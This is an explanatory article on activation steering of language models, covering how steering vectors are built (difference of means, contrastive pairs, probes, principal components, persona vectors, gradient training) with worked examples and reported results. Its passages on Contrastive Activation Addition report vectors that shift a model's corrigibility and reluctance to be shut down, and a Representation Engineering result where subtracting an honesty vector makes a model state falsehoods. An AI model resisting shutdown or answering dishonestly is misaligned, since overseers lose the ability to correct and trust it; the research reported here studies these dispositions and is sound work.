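# Steering vectors: controlling language models through their activations, the access this requires, and how it compares with prompting

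## What activation steering is

Activation steering is a way of controlling a language model by changing the numbers it computes while it runs. The user's text stays the same, and so do the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever runs the model adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to an intermediate result, and the model continues from the altered values. With a suitable vector, it writes more cheerfully or more formally, or keeps returning to the subject of weddings. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called the technique activation engineering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, place it in a wider family of methods that also includes some ways of changing the weights.

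Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering. Most people who want a formal answer from a language model ask for one, which requires only a text box, whereas steering requires access to the model's internal activations. Whether steering is worth the extra access depends on how it works.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

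Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. Every layer computes a new list and adds it to the old one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the sum for one token at one layer. It may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Within a layer, a component called attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and another component then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

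Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a change at one layer reaches all the later ones. Write $h_l$ for the activation that enters layer $l$, and $f_l, \dots, f_L$ for what that layer and the remaining ones contribute. Then

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_l + f_l + f_{l+1} + \dots + f_L$$

A vector added to $h_l$ remains in the final sum unless a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that parts of a model clear out old information this way. The later layers also compute their contributions from the altered stream, so the $f$ terms change too, and attention carries the change to later tokens. The change also influences the token the model produces, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

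### The basic operation

The standard form of steering is a single addition:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation of one token at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, a list with as many entries as $h$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, a number that multiplies every entry of $v$. If an activation had only three entries, (0.5, −1.2, 3.0), then adding the vector (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) at strength 5 would change it to (1.0, 0.8, 2.0).

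A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour that $v$ represents, and a negative one pushes it away. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so the effect of $\alpha$ depends on how large $\alpha v$ is relative to $h$. If $\alpha v$ is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, it overwhelms whatever the model was computing. Turner and colleagues mostly used strengths below 15, but that range is specific to their vectors and models.

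Steering also requires choosing the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues found the middle layers most effective and added their vectors at only some token positions. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, added theirs at every position after the user's prompt.

In the best-known demonstration, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when unsteered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered.

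### Formal answers by three routes

Suppose a company wants its model to answer customers more formally.

Prompting means writing an instruction at the top of the model's input, such as "Use formal language", perhaps with two or three sample answers. The change takes effect at once, and deleting the instruction undoes it.

A developer can fine-tune the model by collecting many formal answers and training it further on them. This changes the weights, so the model becomes more formal whatever the user types, and undoing this requires restoring a saved copy of the old weights.

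An operator can also find a direction in the model's activations that separates formal text from informal text, and add that direction while the model writes. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, did something close to this with Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They gathered sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that used the same word once literally and once as slang (a fire in London, and a film that was "straight fire"), then looked for internal features that were active more often in the slang sentences. At each of the two layers they examined, about ten features ranked among the hundred most slang-related in all three languages. Steering with these features changed how formal the output was in those languages and in six others not used in the search, including Japanese and Amharic. As with a prompt, the operator can turn the effect off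 or adjust it for each request.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point of a journey across it, and steering to deflecting the traveller on the way. The comparison works as long as one remembers that prompts change activations too, since everything a model computes follows from its input. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) even treats prompting as a form of activation steering. On this view, the model works out the change to its activations from the meaning of a prompt, whereas a person fixes a steering vector beforehand.

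Prompting and steering also need different access. Prompting needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and receive outputs, as in a chat window. Steering in the form described above needs white-box access, which is the ability to read a model's activations or weights and, for steering, to change the activations during computation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. For a model run by a provider, as Turner and colleagues pointed out, the provider's system would have to store and expose the activations at the chosen layer, and in 2023 commercial interfaces generally did not do this.

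### Where the idea came from

Arithmetic on a network's internal numbers is older than transformers. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. In a famous example from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "Queen". Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

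Researchers next intervened in a model that generates text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, the design that transformers later displaced, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the unit at +1, the network wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained a stray positive sentence. They were controlling generated text from inside the network, though overwriting one number is cruder than adding a vector.

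The term "steering vector" in its present sense comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether a vector could make GPT-2 (117 million parameters) produce a given sentence word for word without any change to the model's weights. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. When they inserted the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap between texts. The score fell to 34 at the input embedding, and to 7 just before the output, where no layers remain to act on the vector.

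Subramani and colleagues then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences. This is close to present practice, except that every sentence needed its own optimisation. Turner and colleagues removed that step in 2023 by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. On GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a wedding vector at the best layer made the model talk about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

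A steering vector takes minutes to make, so many people will try it. The first account of the work appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2023. LessWrong's index page *Activation Engineering* lists it with dozens of other posts, most of them later.

### Why anyone expects it to work

In an ordinary computer program, adding numbers to an intermediate memory location would produce nonsense. The usual reason to expect better results from changing a language model's activations is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If "formal" is a direction, then moving an activation along it should make the text more formal.

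Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identified at least three ideas that people call the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along a common line. The second is that a linear formula can read a concept off the activations. The third, which steering relies on, is that adding a suitable vector changes one concept without changing others.

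At the last layer the mathematics is simple enough to show. The model gives each possible next word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$, where $h$ is the final activation and $\gamma_y$ is a fixed vector for that word. The odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

and adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ raises this by $\alpha\, v \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$, in exact proportion to $\alpha$. If $v$ is also at right angles to $\gamma_{\text{roi}} - \gamma_{\text{king}}$, the odds of French against English do not move at all. Park and colleagues proved a general version of this and found suitable directions for a range of concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters.

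As Lee and colleagues point out, however, the proof covers only the last layer. Steering usually happens in the middle layers, with many layers of non-linear computation still to come, and there the hypothesis is an assumption. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers up to the end of 2025 that name the hypothesis, 447 of them from that year, and many take it for granted to justify a method.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent all concepts as directions, has known counterexamples (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak form, that they represent some concepts this way, is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or model. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering needs only approximate linearity that is common enough to exploit. That seems right, but researchers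 still have to test whether it holds for each new vector. Turner and colleagues also reason somewhat circularly when they offer the success of steering as evidence for the hypothesis that explains it.

### Consistency and granularity

Comparisons between steering and prompting often focus on which is more consistent and which gives finer control. Consistency and control each cover several properties, and a method can do well on one property and badly on another.

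Consistency can mean that a method works across different inputs, so that a formality vector that works on questions about tax also works on questions about cooking. It can also mean that the effect doesn't depend on wording. Prompts are known to be sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples, so "be formal" and "keep a professional tone" may not have the same effect. Similarly, two sets of example texts for the same behaviour may yield different steering vectors. A third meaning is that the effect lasts through a long conversation. An instruction at the top gets further away as thousands of tokens follow it, while the software can keep adding a vector at every token. Finally, consistency can mean resistance to contrary instructions, as when a customer asks the formal model to be more casual. Whether that resistance is desirable depends on whose wishes should take priority. Ostermann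 and colleagues use "reliability" for stable behaviour under repeated trials, varied inputs and changed conditions, which covers most of these meanings.

Turner and colleagues note that the steering strength $\alpha$ varies continuously, whereas a token is either in the prompt or not. A prompt can also specify degrees, such as "slightly" or "extremely" formal prose, but they are coarser. Increasing $\alpha$ gradually doesn't guarantee that the output will change gradually. When Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment in GPT-2, it stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, and the desserts became "very tasty" at both 1.5 and 2.0.

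Granularity of target is how specific the requested behaviour can be. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, test this at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact words to use. In one example, the broad aim is more redundant prose, the narrower aim is to paraphrase each point immediately, and the narrowest is to include the characters "(i.e.,". A precise method should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, which Ostermann and colleagues call specificity. For example, making a model more formal should not also make it less accurate.

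Steering lets the operator explicitly choose which layers and tokens to act on. Prompting offers no such choice, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The plain formula $h + \alpha v$ does not reproduce this variation because it uses the same $\alpha$ for every token.

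## Building a steering vector from contrasting examples

The formula $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$ requires a vector $v$. The easiest way to get one is to run a model on text that shows a behaviour and on text that doesn't, record the activations, and compare the two sets.

Four papers from 2023 set out the main versions of this method. Wehner and colleagues divide methods of this kind into two jobs: finding how a model represents a concept, and using that to change the model's activations or weights. The four papers differ on both jobs, in which texts they compare, where they read the activations, how they combine them and where they add the result. Their methods have lasted better than their headline results, which came from small models that newer ones have long since replaced. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a neural network for particle physics, calls the difference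 of means the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

### A worked example

Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries. Two examples with the behaviour give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two examples without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and the steering vector is the first minus the second:

$$v = (4, 1) - (1, 2) = (3, -1)$$

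Now the model reads something new, and its activation is $h = (2, 2)$. Adding the vector at strength 0.5 gives

$$h + 0.5v = (2, 2) + (1.5, -0.5) = (3.5, 1.5)$$

The first entry rises because it was larger in the examples with the behaviour, and the second falls a little because it was smaller.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as the language or the format of a question, but not other differences between them. If the formal examples are also longer than the informal ones, the vector will partly represent length as well as formality. Researchers therefore use contrast pairs, each made of two examples that differ, as far as possible, only in the behaviour. They can then subtract within each pair first and average the results. Here the differences are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (5, 1) − (1, 3) = (4, −2), and their average is again (3, −1).

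An average also hides how much the pairs differ. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* points out that individual pairs can respond strongly in opposite directions and cancel out in the mean. For the same reason, it matters how cleanly the two groups of activations separate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this separation predicts how reliably a vector works.

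### One pair: Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues used a single pair of short prompts, a method they named Activation Addition. With $p_+$ for the prompt that has the desired property and $p_-$ for its opposite, the vector at layer $l$ is

$$v = h_l(p_+) - h_l(p_-)$$

The prompts can be single words, such as "Love" and "Hate", or sentences, such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. If one prompt has fewer tokens, it is padded to the length of the other. The subtraction gives one vector for each token position. Turner and colleagues added these vectors to the activations at the start of the user's prompt, at the input to the same layer. A one-word pair therefore changed only the first few positions.

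At strength 2, single-word vectors for a range of topics other than weddings made GPT-2-XL's output relevant to the topic 5–20% more often, for every topic except art. When LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, continued negative film reviews, 41.7% of the continuations turned positive without steering and 66.9% with it. Steering also made the text clumsier, raising its disfluency score from about 6 to about 15.

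Two prompts provide very little data. "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and the vector captures all of their differences. Rimsky and colleagues objected that the method didn't work consistently across behaviours and depended on the prompts. Turner and colleagues disclosed that they printed the most compelling of the first three completions for each vector, and left out one of twelve vectors because its completions were unimpressive. Demonstrations chosen this way show that the effect exists but provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

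### Many pairs: Contrastive Activation Addition

Rimsky and colleagues replaced the single pair with a dataset of hundreds. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition, is the difference of means over pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\, c_+,\, c_-) \in D} \big[ h_l(p, c_+) - h_l(p, c_-) \big]$$

Here $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c_+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $c_-$ is the letter of the other answer. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its developers would like. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by "A" and on the question followed by "B", and read the activation at the letter. The text before the letter is identical in both runs, so the activations can differ only because of the choice of answer.

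The difference between the two activations can also come from the answer letter. An activation for "A" always differs from one for "B", whatever the question, and Rimsky and colleagues saw this clearly when they plotted the activations. If the answer showing the behaviour were always A, the vector would include a push towards the letter A. Using A for that answer in half the pairs and B in the other half removes this push.

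They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by humans), and added them at every token after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, they measured the probability the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 new questions. For corrigibility, it was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For "survival instinct", a reluctance to be shut down, the figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. Sycophancy hardly changed, and adding its vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60.

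To test whether the vectors changed more than the answers to A/B questions, Rimsky and colleagues also posed open questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model endorsed the plan with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Steering had little effect on results in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each vector took less than five minutes to make on one graphics card.

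### Selected attention heads: Inference-Time Intervention

The methods above change the whole residual stream at one layer. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model more truthful by changing only the attention heads related to truth. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own contribution to the stream. LLaMA-7B, the model they mainly used, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

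To find them, they used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a model's activations. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They split it into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each with a label for true or false, and recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair. Then they trained one probe per head on four fifths of the training data and tested it on the rest. The best head, in layer 14, let its probe tell true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. Many heads did no better than chance. Li and colleagues kept the best 48, which is under 5% of the total, and changed the output $x_h$ of each one while the model wrote:

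$$x_h \leftarrow x_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h$$

In this formula, $\theta_h$ is the direction for that head, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. The strength $\alpha$ is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the activations are shifted, and the value chosen after a search was 15. The shift applies at every token the model generates.

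Li and colleagues used the probes to choose the heads, but the probes' weights worked poorly as steering directions. They compared several choices of $\theta_h$ on LLaMA-7B, using a score that combines the truth of the answers with their informativeness. The score was 30.5% without any intervention, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' weights, and 42.3% with the direction from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. A probe finds whatever difference separates the two groups most reliably, which may be a small one that the rest of the model barely uses.

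In the best-known result, the intervention doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Raising the strength further made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but unhelpful. Because the intervention adds the same vector at every token, Li and colleagues could write it into the model's weights once, as a set of constants, and then run the edited model normally.

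### The first principal component: Representation Engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats steering as part of a wider programme for reading and controlling what a model represents. To find a direction, the researchers put examples into a template and record the model's activations. For a concept such as happiness, the template contains a request to consider the amount of happiness in a sentence, the sentence itself, and the unfinished words "The amount of happiness is". The researchers record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, the model processes the same statements under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest, and the researchers record an activation at each token of the response. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

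They then take the differences between paired activations and, instead of averaging them, apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For behaviours like honesty the formula is

$$v = \text{first principal component of } \big\{ (-1)^i \,(h_i^+ - h_i^-) \big\}$$

The factor $(-1)^i$ flips the sign of every second difference, which keeps principal component analysis from removing what the differences share. In the worked example, the two differences were (2, 0) and (4, −2). Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean, here (3, −1), which leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The direction of greatest variation is then (1, −1), which reflects only how the two pairs differ. If we flip the second difference first, the points are (2, 0) and (−4, 2), with mean (−1, 1). Subtracting that mean leaves (3, −1) and (−3, 1), so the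 principal component lies along (3, −1), the same direction as the difference of means. With more pairs, the match is no longer exact.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses an extreme case to argue for taking the mean of the differences rather than their first principal component. If every pair differed by exactly the ideal vector, the mean would equal that vector, but the differences would have no variance, so their first principal component would be undefined. This objection is sound for unflipped differences. Flipping the signs of some differences avoids it, but in this case the first principal component only recovers the direction the mean already gives.

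The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line. Steering with the wrong sign would produce the opposite behaviour. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by projecting both groups of examples onto $v$ and reversing it if the examples with the behaviour have a lower average projection than those without.

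Zou and colleagues used the honesty vector to distinguish honest instructions from dishonest ones, and were right more than 90% of the time on new statements. When they subtracted the vector, a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, adding the vector raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

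A second variant did much better, reaching 47.9% and 54.0%. It computes a new vector for every input by running that input under a truthful and an untruthful instruction and taking the difference. The researchers change several layers in turn, starting with the earliest, because a change at one layer alters the activations at the next. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary run. The operator also has to write a prompt for every vector, so the method is closer to amplifying a prompt than to replacing one.

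Zou and colleagues also compared ways of finding a direction and got a result much like that of Li and colleagues. They looked for the direction in Llama 2 Chat (13 billion parameters) that distinguishes pleasant situations from unpleasant ones. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, identified the pleasant situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference between class means did best overall on tests of classification, steering and removal of the direction.

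### Removing a direction

That third test uses a different operation from addition. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

In the worked example, with $v = (3, -1)$ and $h = (2, 2)$, the product $v \cdot h$ is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, and $\|v\|^2$ is 9 + 1 = 10. The activation therefore contains 0.4 of $v$, which is (1.2, −0.4), and removing it gives

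$$h' = (2, 2) - (1.2, -0.4) = (0.8, 2.4)$$

The result is at right angles to $v$, since 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 2.4 = 0.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes however much of $v$ each activation contains. An activation of (1, 3) has no component along $v$ = (3, −1), so ablation leaves it unchanged, while adding $0.5v$ would shift it. Subtracting $0.5v$ from (2, 2) gives (0.5, 2.5), which overshoots zero because it contains −0.1 of $v$. Ablation can't overshoot and needs no choice of strength. But it can't introduce a behaviour, and zero isn't always the neutral value. In this example, the average activation without the behaviour, (1, 2), contains 0.1 of $v$.

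Researchers ablate a direction mainly to test what it does. If removing the direction makes a model worse at judging pleasantness, then the model was using that direction or something that overlaps with it.

### From a description to a vector: persona vectors

Rimsky and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions, which someone has to write. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated this work with a procedure that needs only a trait and a description of it. Many later studies have used this procedure.

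First, a language model reads the description and writes pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence or opposite. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and a rubric for scoring the answers. Next, the model to be steered answers every question under every prompt. A judge, again a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Researchers then discard the answers that failed to follow their prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025), for instance, describes keeping answers to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that scored below it. Finally, they average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of each answer, average again over the answers in each group, and subtract:

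$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_{x \in D^+} \bar{h}_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|} \sum_{x \in D^-} \bar{h}_l(x)$$

Here $\bar{h}_l(x)$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over the tokens of answer $x$. The last step is again the difference of means, but the data is now free text that the model wrote itself.

The scale of the procedure varies widely. *Neural Transparency* used five pairs of prompts and 400 answers from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure to 240 traits, with 2,400 answers in each direction for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026) used it to audit open models for 53 traits. The choice of model that writes the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters still worked well when small open models wrote the prompts.

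A persona vector captures how an instruction to show a trait changes the model's activations. If no prompt brings out the trait, few or no answers pass the filter, so there is little or nothing to average. The procedure can make a prompt's effect adjustable or stronger, but it can't find behaviour that no prompt can produce. Building a vector by training doesn't have this restriction.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

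These formulas don't specify which layer to use. Rimsky and colleagues tried every layer, adding and subtracting each vector once and measuring the change. Layer 13 or a neighbour worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They already had a hint of where to look from plots of the activations. In the first layers, the examples grouped only by answer letter. About a third of the way up, they began to group by behaviour as well, often suddenly.

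Other researchers rely on earlier findings instead of searching for the best layer. *Persona Matters* (2026) cites findings that middle layers work best and uses one layer for all traits, about halfway through each model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) cites findings that later layers work best and uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Turner and colleagues recommend middle layers, but they found that their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL.

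In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think that using fixed layers has made steering seem less effective than it is. They found that the best layer depends on the behaviour, so a good vector can look useless at a layer chosen for a different behaviour. To narrow the search for the best layer, they measured how well the contrast pairs agree at each layer, using the average cosine similarity between their differences. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is 0.89 for the differences (2, 0) and (4, −2) in the worked example. Steering tended to work at layers where the pairs agreed.

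The test covered 20 behaviours in three models, ranging from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. A search program had 50 attempts to find the best combination of layer and strength. It needed 13.7 attempts on average to come within 5% of the best score it eventually found when it could try every layer, and 8.2 when it could try only the 15 layers with the best agreement. Limiting the search to those layers made the result noticeably worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour.

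Even at a good layer, a single vector may not steer a behaviour well. Ostermann and colleagues give refusal as an example of a behaviour that depends on a small part of activation space, and in many chat models it depends largely on one direction. For some of the behaviours that Robertson and colleagues studied, the pairs gave a consistent direction for any one question, but the direction varied between questions. A single vector then has to be a compromise between those directions, and these behaviours tended to reach lower scores even after a long search.

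Researchers also have to find the strength by trial. Li and colleagues' combined score rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, and Rimsky and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. Strength values can't be compared between methods. A strength of 15 in Inference-Time Intervention means 15 standard deviations at each of 48 heads, while a strength of 1 in Contrastive Activation Addition means one full copy of the average difference. Since the right strength also depends on the layer, Robertson and colleagues searched for both together and had a language model judge every attempt. This search can easily take more computation than building the vector.

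Researchers must choose which tokens to read activations from and which tokens to add the vector to. They now usually add it at every token of the model's answer, as Rimsky and colleagues did, rather than only at the front of the prompt. Some read activations from the last token before the answer begins, while others average them over the answer. Until recently, researchers mostly treated this choice as a detail.

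### How much the source of the activations matters

In July 2026, Ye, Ran and colleagues tested that detail in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They varied only the text the model read and the tokens at which they recorded its activations. The models were Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), all trained to follow instructions.

Of the 20 targets, 11 were everyday things for the model to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, such as angry or full of emoji. The last two were declining to answer and giving nonsensical answers. For each target, the researchers built vectors from 16 source texts and tested them on 70 to 100 unrelated questions, such as what helps when someone feels stuck. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable, so "cat cat cat cat" was a failure. The researchers used up to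 five ways of turning activations into a vector, including the difference of means and principal components, and for each they kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths.

The source text was either an instruction and a question, the same with an answer that followed the instruction, or the answer alone. They read either the last token or the average over all tokens. The average success rates over the three models were:

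| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source contains no example of the behaviour, only the moment at which the model is about to produce one, while the worst is text that plainly shows the behaviour, with the instruction removed. To check that the gap didn't come from the search over settings, Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The best source still beat averaged answers by 20 percentage points on Llama, 29 on Qwen and 28 on Gemma.

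The last prompt token's lead over the full text, including the answer, is much less secure. On Qwen, the last prompt token scored 50.6% and the full text 52.7%. Gemma is the only model for which Ye and colleagues break the results down by method. There, the difference of means reached 76.7% from the last prompt token and 78.6% from the average over instruction, question and answer, while principal components of the differences reached 82.7% and 82.6%. Much of the gap between the two in Gemma's average across methods comes from principal components computed without subtracting negative examples, a method few people would choose. The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best settings in each search. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with independent labels on 87% of a sample.

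To explain their results, Ye and colleagues argue that activations just before an answer have to prepare the behaviour, whereas those afterwards may only record that it has occurred. The two are hard to separate in a style such as anger, because the activations at each angry word also prepare the next one. They therefore tested 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Vectors from the token before the answer steered the model far better than vectors from text that included the answer.

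They also built a direction from activations just before the behaviour and used the formula for directional ablation to remove it from the vectors built from full texts with answers. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both produce angry text probably overlap wherever they came from, and removing one from the other would reduce success under almost any explanation.

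Robertson and colleagues, who followed the persona vectors procedure, reached a different practical conclusion. In their experiments, vectors averaged over the answer's tokens steered better than vectors taken from the last token of the prompt, which they kept only for choosing layers. The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The persona vectors procedure keeps the instruction in context while the model writes but averages over the answer's tokens alone, and none of the six sources in the table does exactly that. Both studies support recording the activations with the instruction present.

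Ye and colleagues report that their largest gain came from matching the two texts in each pair more closely. They gave the model an instruction, three worked examples, a new question and the start of an answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", which the model was about to complete with "dog". They took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same question and partial answer without the instruction and examples. Averaging these differences gave success rates of 86.3% on Gemma, 72.5% on Qwen and 54.6% on Llama, compared with 60.1%, 58.4% and 34.8% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples. The two texts in each closely matched pair end in the same words, so the subtraction cancels the topic of the question and the partial answer, which ordinary negative examples leave partly in the vector.

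## Training a steering vector, or taking one from features inside the model

Researchers compute a difference of means from activations alone, so they have to steer with the resulting vector to find out how the later layers will respond to it. They can also train a vector by choosing the responses they want and adjusting the vector until the model is likely to write them. Or they can look for an existing direction, either in a second network trained on the model's activations or in the model's own neurons.

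### Fitting a vector by gradient descent

Subramani and colleagues fitted a separate vector to every sentence. The usual method now fits one vector to many examples. Researchers freeze the model's weights, so that only $v$ changes during training. In the simplest version, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call a supervised steering vector, the aim is

$$\max_v \; \sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

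Here $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is the response the researchers want, and $y_t$ is token number $t$ of that response. With $v$ added to its activations, the model reads $x$ and the tokens of $y$ before $y_t$, then assigns a probability to $y_t$. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each entry of $v$ would affect the total, moves $v$ in the direction that raises the total, and repeats.

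One case is small enough to do by hand. Suppose $v$ acts at the last layer, the activation is $h = (2, 2)$, and only two words can come next: "Hello", with the fixed vector (1, 0), and "Hey", with (0, 1). Both words score 2, so each has a probability of 50%. The wanted word is "Hello", and the gradient is

$$\big(1 - P(\text{Hello})\big)\,(\gamma_{\text{Hello}} - \gamma_{\text{Hey}}) = 0.5 \times (1, -1) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

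Starting from zero, a step of size 1 gives $v = (0.5, -0.5)$ and raises the probability of "Hello" to 73%. The next gradient is smaller, about (0.27, −0.27), and a step along it raises the probability to 82%. The steps keep shrinking, but the probability never reaches 100%, so $v$ would grow as long as training continued. A vector that grows too long damages the text, just as too high a steering strength does, so researchers have to stop the training or add a penalty on the vector's length.

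When $v$ acts in a middle layer, the gradient has to pass back through all the layers above it, which requires more access than reading and changing activations does.

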